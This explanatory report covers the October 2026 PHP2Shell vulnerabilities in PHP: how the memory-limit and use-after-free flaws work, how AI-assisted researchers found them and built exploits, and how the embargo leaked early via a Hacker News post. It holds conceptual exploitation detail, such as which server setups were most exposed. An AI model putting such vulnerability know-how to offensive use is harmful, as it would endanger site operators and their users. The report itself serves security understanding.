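# The early leak of the PHP2Shell vulnerabilities in October 2026

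## The two PHP flaws and how secret fixes are coordinated

PHP2Shell is the cloud-security company Wiz's name for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of most websites. Researchers at the security firm Calif, at OpenAI and at Wiz found the flaws with the help of AI. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online on 20 October 2026, while the fix was still secret and about a day before PHP's maintainers released it. On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Some sites went offline before a fix was available, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*.

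### What PHP is and how much of the web uses it

PHP code runs on the server. When someone asks for a page, the web server hands the request to PHP, which runs the site's program, often fetches text from a database, and sends back the finished page. Many people who run a PHP site have never written any PHP. They installed WordPress, Drupal or Joomla, which are ready-made PHP programs for managing a website. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) explains that sites built on any of these programs may be exposed because the flaws are in PHP itself. Updating WordPress did not protect a site from them.

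PHP is also used in products other than websites. CIRCL (2026), a Luxembourg security centre that republishes vulnerability records, lists several Siemens industrial products and PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, among the products affected by the first flaw.

News reports usually put PHP's share of the web at 70%, a figure from W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026) put the share at 70.2% on 26 August 2026, and it has since fallen to 69.0% in W3Techs' *World Wide Web Technology Surveys* (2026). The percentage covers only sites "whose server-side programming language we know", so it excludes sites that give no sign of their language.

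The 70% figure also depends on W3Techs' counting rules, which are set out in its *Technologies Overview*. W3Techs leaves out empty sites, duplicates and domains that only redirect, and it treats all the blogs under wordpress.com as a single website. It counts a whole site as using PHP if it finds PHP on one page, so a company with a shop written in Java and a forgotten blog written in PHP is counted as a PHP user. The survey counts sites regardless of their traffic, and PHP is less common among the highest-ranked ones. In March 2026 its share was 71.9% overall and 57.8% among the top 1,000 sites, according to W3Techs' *Usage of PHP as server-side programming language broken down by ranking* (2026). "70% of websites" is therefore a fair description of how many sites contain some PHP, but a poor estimate of how many an attacker could have broken into.

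### What goes wrong inside PHP

PHP allocates memory for each request, fills it with data while handling the request, and frees it at the end. Both flaws can disrupt this process when something fails partway through.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, can occur when a request reaches memory_limit, the setting that caps how much memory one request may use. PHP then abandons the request by jumping out of the code it was running, which skips the rest of the step in progress. If that step had reserved space for a piece of internal data but had not finished filling it in, the space still holds leftover bytes. PHP's cleanup code then treats those bytes as valid data and acts on them, which corrupts memory. An attacker who can influence those bytes may be able to use the corruption to take control of the program.

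According to the official summary that CIRCL reproduces, an attacker can trigger the fault consistently by running PHP out of memory in any of several ways. The fault therefore does not depend on chance, although the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes it as a request reaching the limit "at exactly the wrong moment".

Exploiting CVE-2026-109619 takes two requests to the same PHP worker process, which handles visitors' requests one after another. When a request ends, its memory becomes free for reuse. A fatal error at the wrong point can leave behind a pointer (a stored memory address) to that memory. If a later request follows the pointer before PHP has reset it, PHP reads memory that may now hold different data. This is called a use-after-free bug, a well-known starting point for attacks.

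What an attacker could do depended on how the server ran PHP. Two common arrangements are mod_php, which runs PHP as a module inside the Apache web server, and PHP-FPM, in which the web server passes requests to a separate pool of PHP workers. The strongest result was on mod_php, where the PHP Foundation reported that researchers used the out-of-memory flaw to achieve full remote code execution (RCE), which means running their own code on the server over the network. The attack worked with default settings and without logging in. The researchers also confirmed RCE through that flaw on PHP-FPM, but only by way of code in the website's own application. The evidence for the stale-pointer flaw was narrower, consisting of a confirmed use-after-free, a crashed worker, and RCE against one real application on Apache with mod_php.

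In the security advisory on its news page *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing*, the PHP team (2026) nonetheless counted every PHP installation that serves web requests as at risk, with mod_php most at risk. It is hard to say how many sites use mod_php. W3Techs finds Apache on 21.0% of sites, but Apache can also work with PHP-FPM, and the survey may miss Apache on sites behind a relay service such as Cloudflare.

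A login page does not protect a site from these attacks. PHP receives each request, splits it into parts and sets up memory before it runs any of the application's code, including the login page. On mod_php, the attack can start before that code runs, and so before the site checks a password. On PHP-FPM, the attack does pass through the site's own code, but every site runs some code for visitors who have not logged in, such as the code that displays the login form.

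An attacker who gets in has the same permissions as the PHP process. The security firm Malwarebytes, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*, said attackers would likely use this access to steal the application's data, alter the site's content, or install a backdoor for later. The PHP team listed several settings that could reduce the risk but warned that none of them made an installation safe, so operators had to patch each server to protect it. Removing the memory limit, for example, takes away the easiest trigger for the first flaw, but a server that really does run out of memory can still reach the faulty code.

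### Catalogue numbers, scores and proofs of concept

A CVE identifier is the catalogue number of a publicly tracked software flaw. It consists of a year and a serial number, and it gives vendors, scanning tools and newspapers a common way to refer to the same bug. Organizations called numbering authorities issue the identifiers. The PHP Group has been the numbering authority for PHP's core since 2019 (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*), so it can publish an advisory and its CVE identifier without waiting for anyone else.

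A flaw gets its CVE number before the public record appears. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544 (GCVE-0-2026-17544)* (2026) shows that PHP reserved the number for an unrelated PHP flaw on 27 July 2026 and published the record on 30 July. During such a gap, insiders can use the number to refer to the flaw. An attacker who finds only the number learns that a flaw exists but not how it works, because there is no public record to read.

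CVSS scores rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scorers answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can strike over the network, whether the attack requires an account, and how much damage it would do. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. The PHP team gave both flaws 9.2 under CVSS 4.0, even though the public evidence for the first was much stronger.

Severity also differs from the likelihood of attack, which is estimated by a separate score called EPSS. The same unrelated flaw, CVE-2026-17544, can let a stranger run code on some PHP sites, yet Wiz's *CVE-2026-17544* gives it an EPSS score of only about 0.43%.

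A proof of concept is code, or sometimes a recording, meant to show that a flaw can be exploited. The label covers everything from a script that crashes PHP on one unusual setup to a working break-in. According to Daubois, PHP's developers ask for the smallest script that triggers the problem, try to reproduce it on builds like those people actually use, and check the claimed impact, which determines the severity. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, they published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that duplicated others, could not be reproduced or did not amount to vulnerabilities. Nobody does this checking for proofs of concept published outside that process. On 21 October, Recorded Future found several public code repositories with purported PHP2Shell exploits, which varied in whether they worked and how closely they related to the confirmed flaws.

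### How an embargo works

Coordinated disclosure means keeping a flaw private until a fix is ready, then publishing both together. Under an embargo, everyone who learns of the flaw agrees not to publish anything about it, including fixes, before a set time.

A secret fix starts with a private report to the people who can repair the code. For PHP, that is the security team, a small group of volunteers and funded developers who triage reports and fix flaws in PHP's core. Team member Daubois asks reporters to use a private form and not to nudge the team with a public issue, because "that tells everyone about the bug before there's a fix".

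The PHP security team runs separately from the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some PHP developers. In May 2026 the Foundation set up its own Ecosystem Security Team, which works alongside the PHP security team. The Foundation and the PHP security team overlap in practice, as Daubois joined the Foundation in July to help the security team with its reports. In October 2026 the security team gave the public advance notice of the release, and the Foundation published the long account of how the flaws were discovered and how the secret leaked.

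Under the disclosure plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP case, the maintainers next decide who else to tell about a flaw, and in what order, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Distributors, the organisations that turn PHP's source code into installable packages or container images, are told early because many operators get PHP from them. A distributor has to fit the patch to the versions it ships, build the packages and test them. If it first saw the patch on release day, its users would be exposed until that work was done. So the PHP team gave the patches in advance to Linux distributions and to vendors that support old PHP versions.

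Companies that filter web traffic also have a reason to be told early. Many sites sit behind a web application firewall (WAF), which blocks requests that match known attack patterns, and writing a rule to block an attack requires knowing roughly what it looks like. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* names Wiz and Cloudflare among the partners who helped prepare protections before disclosure. Each organisation told early is also another that could leak information.

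The agreement makes it awkward for insiders to answer outsiders' questions. Before the release, somebody publicly suggested that switching off one PHP feature might be enough. In a reply that Tsai reproduces, the PHP core developer Gina Peter Banyard said that only upgrading would do, and added, "I sadly know too much."

Everyone then publishes at the same moment. The PHP security team's advance notice gave the hour, 14:00 UTC on 21 October, along with the number of flaws and their scores, but withheld the affected versions and all technical detail. That was enough for operators to have staff ready. The shared hour matters because a distributor that ships early protects its own customers but exposes everyone else's, since a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. PHP is open source, so anyone can compare the old and new code, find the few places that changed without searching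 the whole codebase, and work out what was wrong.

A case from three months earlier shows how quickly exploit tools can follow a fix. On 17 July 2026, WordPress released fixes for a different pair of flaws with a similar name, wp2shell. Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber, who had discovered one of them, published the same day but withheld the technical details, according to Tenable. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that proof-of-concept tools still appeared within hours and that scanning followed immediately. Searchlight released its full account only after that. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) found that some requests in its attack data tested parts of the exploit itself rather than just looking for vulnerable sites.

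None of these companies traced how the first tool-writers worked out the flaw, but because the discoverer kept quiet, the most likely source is the patch and the brief advisories. The delay can be longer, as with CVE-2026-17544, for which Wiz recorded no public proof of concept until about two weeks after disclosure. A flaw that exposes a large part of the web to attackers, as PHP2Shell did, will attract more effort than one in an obscure arithmetic function.

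While an embargo lasts, operators who haven't been told about the flaws are running vulnerable servers without knowing it. In this case, OpenAI says the coordination lasted about two months. An embargo is worthwhile only while attackers don't know about the flaws either, so the PHP security team's notice reserved the right to release earlier if details of either flaw became public or evidence of attacks appeared.

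## How the fix was prepared, 2024 to October 2026

PHP's developers saw the first signs of the memory flaw, CVE-2026-109618, in 2024, two years before they released a fix. They drafted several repairs but could not agree on one. The work became urgent only in August 2026, when outside researchers showed that they could use the flaw to take over a server.

### The 2024 audit

In 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, paid for it. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The auditors reported 27 issues, 17 of which affected security.

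While fixing one of those issues, a core developer contracted by the PHP Foundation noticed that PHP could misbehave when it ran out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation, an attack seemed possible in theory, but nobody found a concrete way to carry one out, and bugs with clear effects took priority.

The auditors had come close to finding the same problem. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, now at the security company Tolmo, describes the audit in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* (2026). Five people spent 57 days on the audit. In the part of the engine where the 2026 flaws lay, they read the code line by line and built malformed requests by hand. Two of their findings there belonged to the same class of defect as PHP2Shell. They could crash PHP reliably and suspected a more serious flaw behind the crash, but they filed it as a denial of service, an attack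 that knocks a site offline without breaking into it.

Kirov partly blames the test setup. The team ran everything on PHP-FPM, which kills the worker process after this particular crash, so the corrupted memory disappears with it. Under mod_php, the process keeps running with the corrupted memory. Kirov recently returned to the 2024 software and test case to measure how far the team had been from the serious version of the defect. That version required changing three characters in the request, adding 923 characters of filler, and using a server running mod_php.

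Kirov doubts that a more diligent audit would have caught the problem. Even with the three characters changed, a server still running PHP-FPM would have produced the same harmless-looking crash, and the auditors would have reached the same verdict with more confidence.

The Foundation credits its own developer with the 2024 discovery, while Calif writes that the auditors found the out-of-memory problem. Both accounts can be right if the auditors reported a symptom and the developer found the cause while fixing it.

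Outsiders could tell that something remained unfixed. Quarkslab finished its report, *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025), in September 2024. According to the report's document history, the company removed details of security issues in February 2025 "until fixes are applied". In the company's post about the audit, Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues wrote that the public version hid two issues whose fixes were "complex and in progress", and they gave the identifier of a high-severity finding, CVE-2024-8928. Coopersmith (2025), an Oracle engineer, pointed out on a public mailing list in April that this identifier still had no published record. According to Tolmo, it still had none when the PHP2Shell fix came out.

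In its summary of the audit, the PHP Foundation announced that PHP's developers had "addressed all identified issues". The summary mentioned four CVE identifiers but listed only three. It gave site operators no reason to worry, although Quarkslab's post showed that PHP had a serious unfixed flaw, which operators could do nothing about.

### Why the fix stalled

The security team developed several competing repairs for the out-of-memory problem. Each had a cost, and the costs fell on different people.

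One problem was backward compatibility. When an update changes how PHP behaves, some programs that used to work stop working. Operators who have experienced this tend to put off later updates, including security fixes.

Another was a new opening for denial of service. The Foundation has not described the design in question, but a repair could create such an opening if, for example, PHP shut down the whole worker process whenever a request ran out of memory. No corrupted data would survive, but an attacker could keep the site offline by repeatedly sending requests that used up the memory.

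The remaining drawback involved extensions, which are compiled add-ons that give PHP extra functions. Extensions work directly with the engine's memory, and many come from outside developers. A repair that changed the engine's rules would have required those developers to change their code too. The security team thought coordinating them was impossible, and the need for secrecy would have made it even harder.

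*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) attributes one of these drawbacks to each of three repairs. The Foundation does not say how many designs there were or which drawbacks applied to which design.

Any fix needed the whole team's agreement, and every candidate gave someone a good reason to object. Members also feared shipping the wrong fix. Leaving the bug alone did no visible harm, since nobody knew how to exploit it. The few developers who understood the engine well enough had many other duties, and work on the fix stopped and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" caused by the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. It says the team has since begun moving towards majority decisions.

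The team drafted repairs in 2024, so Greig's statement that officials "took no action" that year is too harsh. Kirov, whose own findings remained unfixed, also rejects the idea that someone ignored a warning and calls the team's choice defensible given what it knew.

The Foundation's diagnosis may still overemphasize consensus. Once a working exploit existed, largely the same team finished the repair in ten weeks. More people were working on the problem full time by then, which explains some of the change. But the exploit also ruled out waiting, which had been the easiest option for a divided group to agree on.

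### Who found the attacks in 2026

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. The programme gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's models and to security engineers who use them. According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits' engineers check each finding before passing it on, because the models produce many false alarms, and each project's maintainers decide which patches to ship and how to disclose the flaws. Calif joined as a partner to help find flaws and coordinate their disclosure.

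PHP was not among the first projects OpenAI announced. The PHP Foundation says it got PHP into the programme. Calif recalls choosing PHP as a target and then inviting the Foundation through Volker Dusch, to whom Calif's researcher Stefan Esser provided an introduction. Dusch had held a new, grant-funded post at the Foundation since May. The Foundation said at the time that the post was created partly to give researchers and maintainers a trusted go-between in emergencies.

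Calif began its audit on 30 July and dates its first discovery to 1 August. It found a way to make PHP run out of memory at a harmful moment and used it to build an attack on WordPress. It then searched for better variants and found two more, which led to reliable attacks on mod_php and PHP-FPM. Dusch recalls an email from Calif asking for an urgent meeting. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), he says Calif had a minimal exploit running in a Docker container, a self-contained software package that anyone can start and test. When the security team saw it, everyone agreed that the problem was real.

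A Calif researcher whom the Foundation names as Ryan A. filed the formal report on 11 August. According to Greig, Calif has also credited another researcher, whom Greig does not name, with first discovering the flaw and developing an exploit.

OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day. The Foundation treats this as an independent discovery, although Calif was using an OpenAI model in an OpenAI programme. Wiz reported more attack vectors on 24 August, and OpenAI reported others on 18 September.

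OpenAI credits Wiz with discovering both flaws independently, a larger contribution than "further attack vectors" suggests. Wiz lists four exploitable bugs, two under each CVE identifier. Under the first identifier, its researchers ran code on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in. They also read memory from PHP workers regardless of which application was running, and that memory can hold passwords and keys from other visitors' requests. Under CVE-2026-109619, the stale-pointer flaw, they took over Drupal with one bug and WordPress with the other. The Foundation mentions only one application for that flaw, so the official summary understated the evidence for it.

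Greig also counts Trail of Bits among the finders. The Foundation says only that Trail of Bits has been auditing PHP more recently, which is not enough to count it as a finder.

### What AI did and what people did

Calif's researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not leave it to search PHP unaided. They had expected to find nothing critical, because AI labs and others had already searched PHP's code extensively. Earlier in the year, the Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, but that scan did not cause the alarm that Calif's report did.

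Calif attributes its success to "asking the right questions", which came from Esser's work in 2004. That year, Esser discovered the first remotely exploitable flaw involving PHP's memory limit, and considered it so serious that the exploit stayed private. Two companies that sold exploits later wrote their own. In 2020 a user reported that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but little came of it. Someone who knew this history had good reason to ask what else PHP leaves behind when memory runs out.

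If OpenAI and Wiz did find the flaw independently, it could be found without Esser's hint. But the hint shows that in Calif's case a person chose where to look.

AI seems to have made more difference at the next stage, turning the defect into an attack. An attacker has to chain several flaws together and adapt the chain to each application's memory layout, which takes many rounds of testing and debugging. Wiz says AI models let its researchers build and adapt working exploits for several applications in hours, and that the task would otherwise have been barely practical for people. Wiz sells security products and benefits when a threat looks new and large, but its claim fits the history, since people found the defect in 2024 and could not exploit it. However, Esser and the two companies exploited the 2004 flaw by hand, so experts might eventually have exploited this one without AI.

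The security team uses AI to validate reports and to group those that share a cause, but the PHP Foundation says that "a person makes every call and works on every patch". Dusch, who handled communication, credits the C code to Ilija Tovilo, Arnaud Le Blanc and Jakub Zelenka, who worked on it for days and nights. The Foundation pays all three to work full time.

### Ten weeks of repairs

Ten weeks passed between Calif's report on 11 August and the release on 21 October. The fix was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff throughout, and the work eventually continued around the clock and on weekends.

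The fix was difficult mainly because the flaw was a pattern that could occur in many places in PHP's code. "Every place means if we miss one it's a problem," Dusch told Barnes. A missed instance would have required another release, and the first patch would have shown attackers what kind of mistake to search for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also attributed the long timeline to the complexity of the work, which it said required major changes to the PHP engine.

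New reports also kept arriving during the work. OpenAI sent its additional attack vectors on 18 September, more than five weeks into the repair and less than five weeks before the release, and the developers had to check that their patch covered each one. They also faced the risk that had divided the team in 2024, that a hurried change to memory management could break programs or extensions on a large share of the web.

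Once written, the patch still had to pass through distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, the official images on Docker Hub, and the many images that other people build on top of those. Because the flaws were so severe, the team also helped coordinate backports, which are fixes adapted to old PHP versions, for versions it no longer supported. Nobody has published how much of the ten weeks went into writing the patch and how much into preparing its delivery.

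### The embargo group and the risk of a leak

The PHP team could reach Linux distributors itself, but it lacked direct contacts at the large cloud hosts. OpenAI and Wiz approached those companies on its behalf, Dusch told Barnes. The team also worked with firewall vendors such as Cloudflare so they could have blocking rules ready before release day.

Wiz thanks Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), Akamai, AWS, Cloudflare, Fastly, Google, Imperva, Microsoft, Vercel and "many others" for preparing guidance and protections. Tom's Hardware reports that government cybersecurity agencies also took part. One board member counted close to 100 vendors in the group. According to Constantin, they were working towards a joint release on 22 October, which agrees with the Foundation's timeline.

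The group was large partly because of AI. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies wanted patches ready at the moment of disclosure because current models can quickly produce exploits for newly revealed flaws. As attackers get faster at working from a published patch, more vendors need to have it in advance.

Each additional organisation and each week of waiting made a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in any week, independently of the others. If *n* organisations know about the flaws for *t* weeks, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.999 raised to the power *n* × *t*. Ten organisations would have about a 90% chance of keeping the secret for ten weeks. A hundred would have about a 37% chance over the same period, but about 82% if they learned of the flaws only two weeks before the release.

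The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the real group did not have 100 members from the start. The calculation still shows how the organisers could reduce the risk. They could do little to shorten the repair, but they could delay telling each vendor until it needed to start work. It is unclear how far they did this. The Foundation describes weeks of work by many parties, so some vendors must have known for a good while.

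The chance of a leak probably also rose as the planned release approached. Early on, a vendor might need to tell only a few engineers about the flaws. By the last week, it would have built packages, tested firewall rules and written customer notices, which involves more staff and leaves finished material that someone could publish by mistake. The Foundation says that the coordination worked well until two days before the planned release, which fits this explanation but cannot prove it, since it is only one case.

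Quarkslab, the Foundation and a few others kept the details of the 2024 findings private for two years, even though the blanked pages made it obvious that something was being withheld. The group was small, and the secret was less valuable because nobody in the group could turn the defect into an attack. In 2026 the group was much larger and had knowledge that could be used to compromise servers across the web.

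Even if everyone who knew about the flaw kept quiet, waiting carried the risk that an outsider might find it independently. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all reported it within two weeks of one another. Attackers with comparable models could have found it at any point in those ten weeks and would have had no reason to tell PHP.

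## The Hacker News post and the decision to release a day early

According to the PHP Foundation, the two CVE identifiers began circulating online at around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October 2026. A user called petecooper had posted them on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026), written the same day by the security vendor Threat Landscape, traces the first public mention of the flaws to this post. The post later disappeared, but screenshots and summaries had already spread on X and Mastodon.

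### What petecooper got right

petecooper cited a "reliable source" and wrote that an announcement of two RCE flaws in PHP, with a CVSS score of 10.0, would come on 22 October at 18:00 Central European Summer Time. Accounts differ on what else was in the post. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, writes that it also contained the CVE identifiers, the claim that both flaws went back to PHP 5, and a warning that attackers could take over servers. Threat Landscape attributes the identifiers and the PHP 5 claim to a related post on X. Poireault is probably right about the identifiers, because petecooper later apologised for a post about those two numbers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

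The main points of the news were correct. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws with those identifiers, and both can let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The date was also correct when petecooper posted it. The security firm watchTowr, which knew about the embargo, gave the planned time as Thursday 22 October at 11:00 in New York (15:00 UTC). The time petecooper gave converts to 16:00 UTC, so the hour was probably wrong.

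The day was the easiest part of the post to guess. PHP's maintainers publish new versions every four weeks. The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum, reports that the 19 November release was part of this cycle, and four weeks before that is 22 October. The maintainers had also announced a test version of PHP 8.6 for 22 October in PHP's *News Archive* (2026). Anyone who followed the calendar could expect new versions that Thursday but could not know that the release would fix two critical flaws.

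The 10.0 score was too high, since PHP's security team rated both flaws 9.2. Under CVSS 4.0, the version PHP uses, a 10.0 requires serious damage to other systems as well as to the vulnerable one. The difference mattered little in practice, because both scores count as critical.

PHP's maintainers have confirmed only part of the claim about old versions. They fixed the flaws in PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and also supplied source code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, so the flaws go back at least to PHP 7.4, which came out in 2019. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, writes that they had been in PHP for more than a decade. The PHP 5 claim is plausible but still unconfirmed, because PHP 7.0 came out in December 2015 and is also more than ten years old.

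"Server takeover" was a fair warning but imprecise, because an attacker gets only the permissions of the PHP process. On a well-configured server, those permissions do not give control of the whole machine.

### What attackers and defenders could learn

An attacker who read the post on Tuesday afternoon could not have used it to attack anything. As reported, the post did not indicate that the faulty code was in PHP's memory management and error handling, describe the kind of request that triggers either flaw, or mention that mod_php was the most exposed setup. Looking up the identifiers would not have helped, because both were still reserved and had no public description, according to Threat Landscape.

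Attackers did gain a reason to look for a critical flaw in PHP. Even Calif's researchers had doubted that one still existed, but anyone who believed petecooper no longer had that doubt. The PHP 5 claim also narrowed the search, because attackers could rule out code added later. They could also use the announcement date to estimate how long they had before operators could start patching.

Attackers had about 48 hours. That was enough time for a skilled team with a strong AI model to find the defect, since Calif had made its first discovery about two days into its audit. But even with Stefan Esser's experience, Calif needed another ten days to report an attack that worked without special conditions. An attacker who started from the post alone was unlikely to have a reliable attack by Thursday. The risk was greater from someone who had already been studying the same part of PHP and now had a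 deadline.

Site operators could use the same information to list their PHP servers, check which versions they ran and arrange for staff to be available. At that point, they could protect the servers only by taking them offline.

At first the news rested on one forum user and an unnamed source, and a reader could reasonably have taken it for a hoax. A few hours later, watchTowr confirmed on X that the flaws were real. "We were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET," the company wrote, in a statement that Threat Landscape reproduces. The company told people to patch when they could, declined to share more and made clear that other researchers had discovered the flaws. It also corrected a typing error in the statement's identifiers.

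watchTowr disclosed no technical detail, but it did tell attackers that the search was worth their time, and it revealed that an embargo existed. In return, operators who might have ignored an anonymous rumour had a reason to prepare that evening. PHP's own notice served the same purpose and came with an exact release time, so watchTowr's confirmation was most useful in the hours before the notice appeared.

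The independent security researcher Kevin Beaumont helped spread the news. Poireault's link for the deleted Hacker News post leads to Beaumont's Mastodon account. Beaumont also used PHP's pre-release builds to work out which versions would probably contain the fixes, and correctly identified 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. Attackers learned little from the list, since each number was the next one after PHP's latest releases, 8.5.11, 8.4.26, 8.3.35 and 8.2.34. It was more useful to operators, who could prepare their update scripts and know which versions to check for afterwards.

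### petecooper's apology

petecooper later returned to Hacker News to apologise. The purpose of the original post, Tom's Hardware reports, was to alert other people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle that the coming release was important and urgent. That explanation fits the calendar. Because 22 October was an ordinary release day, an operator might well have left the update for the following week.

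petecooper wrote, "At the time of posting, I didn't know about any embargo," and added that a contact had said there wasn't one. petecooper acknowledged that the post had affected the disclosure schedule and caused extra work, and took full responsibility.

Outsiders cannot verify what petecooper knew. The post reportedly gave only a date, a severity and two CVE identifiers, with nothing about how to attack PHP, which is consistent with wanting to warn operators. But a CVE identifier with no public description suggests that the vendor has not yet announced the flaw. It would have been sensible to ask PHP's security team before posting, whatever the contact had said.

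By this account, petecooper had never agreed to the embargo, so the headline about a user who "broke" it is misleading in that respect. The information had already spread beyond the group that was meant to keep it secret.

petecooper may not have been the only source, either. Tom's Hardware reports that leaks were coming from multiple users. The related post on X could be an example, but its significance depends on which account of the Hacker News post is correct. If Threat Landscape is right that the identifiers and the PHP 5 claim came from X, the person who posted there knew things that petecooper had not published. If Poireault is right, that person may only have been repeating petecooper. In the first case, the secret would probably have come out on Tuesday even if petecooper had stayed silent.

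### Why PHP moved the release by one day

Once the identifiers were public, PHP's security team could keep the original date, release the fix immediately, or choose a time in between.

Keeping the date would have given every vendor the preparation time it had planned on, and the leak's lack of technical details also favored waiting. But waiting would have given attackers two full days to search for the flaws and made the remaining details harder to keep secret. Close to 100 vendors knew about the flaws, and their customers and journalists now had a specific question to ask them. Each vendor also had to consider that another might publish first.

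According to Greig, the PHP Foundation argued that an immediate release was not possible because the fix was still being packaged. Releasing it then would have ended the secrecy and let attackers start studying the fix before most operators could install it, since distributors did not have their packages ready.

The choice between releasing and waiting therefore depended mainly on what attackers already knew. Suppose the packages needed another twelve hours. If PHP released the source code at once, attackers would have the patch while most operators had nothing to install, whereas if it waited, they would have only a rumour. Waiting is safer as long as attackers would learn much more from the patch than from the rumour. Once the packages are ready, further delay helps only operators who need time to get staff in place, and it gives attackers more time to search.

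The security team chose the middle course and set the release for 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October, 25 hours earlier than the time watchTowr had given. It announced the new time on 20 October in a notice on PHP's website headed "Upcoming Critical PHP Security Release". The team urged all PHP users to prepare and promised to list the affected and fixed versions with the release.

The team didn't mention the leak, the CVE identifiers or remote code execution in its notice, although these details were already circulating. Operators had to rely on watchTowr and news reports to connect the notice with the CVE identifiers they had seen online. Government security agencies, including the EU's CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, passed the warning on.

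The release time of 14:00 UTC suited Europe and the eastern United States. It was 16:00 in Paris and 10:00 in New York, but 07:00 in California and 23:00 in Tokyo. It was also close to the time of day originally planned, so vendors could move their staffing plans forward a day with few changes. If the team had released the fix as soon as the last package was ready, it might have come out in the middle of the night for most of the people who had to install it.

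Releasing a day early left less time for packaging. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that the volunteer maintainer Ondřej Surý prepared installable packages after PHP moved up the release. Some of the work needed to make the fix usable depended on a volunteer who could not simply hand the extra hours to colleagues on another shift.

The team also reserved the right to release earlier "should details of either vulnerability become public" or if evidence of active exploitation appeared. If attackers have the details or a working exploit, withholding the fix hides little from them, and operators who can build PHP themselves would benefit from having it at once.

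The first condition was arguably met before Wednesday afternoon, because Calif mistakenly published a video that showed more about the flaws, and the distributor Chainguard published the fix early on Wednesday. The Foundation examined several purported exploits that circulated on Tuesday evening and, Greig reports, found none that worked. That may explain why the team did not release overnight. But the team had only reserved the right to release earlier, without promising to do so, and it kept almost exactly to the time it had announced.

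The second condition involves an attack that the team may not have known about. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches shipped, which would be around 17 October. The team had apparently seen no such evidence on 20 October, since the notice described exploitation as something that might still appear. If Amazon had recognised the attempt at the time and reported it, the case for a faster release would have been much stronger, even before petecooper's post.

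Moving the release by one day was a reasonable decision, given what the team appears to have known. It roughly halved the time attackers could work from the leak before the release, and it gave operators a fixed hour to prepare for. A release on Wednesday morning might have been better, depending on when the slower distributors finished their packages, but nobody has published those times. Chainguard's early release shows only that one distributor was ready.

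### Reconciling the dates

The table gives the times of the main events in UTC. The times for watchTowr and Beaumont come from the IDs of the posts that Poireault links to, since X and Mastodon both encode the posting time in a post's ID.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin circulating | The PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, 16:39 | Beaumont posts about the leak on Mastodon | Calculated from a link in Poireault |
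| 20 October, 18:26 | watchTowr confirms the flaws on X | Calculated from a link in Poireault |
| 20 October, 19:45 | Beaumont lists the likely fixed versions | Calculated from a link in Poireault |
| 20 October, by 21:39 | PHP's notice is public | Windows Forum |
| 21 October, early | Chainguard publishes the fix | Greig |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixed versions | EconoTimes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Release time in PHP's notice | *News Archive* |
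| 22 October, 15:00 | Original release time | watchTowr, in Threat Landscape |

PHP posted its notice no later than 21:39 UTC, when Windows Forum published *PHP Critical Security Release Set for October 21* (2026), which covered the announcement. Operators therefore had at least 16 hours' warning. Poireault dates the notice to 21 October, but this must be wrong because the Windows Forum article appeared before then.

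The release time comes from a joint statement by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which EconoTimes cites. The Hacker News puts it at around 14:00 UTC. If ENISA's time is right, PHP released the fix 20 minutes ahead of schedule and 22 hours and 40 minutes after the identifiers began circulating.

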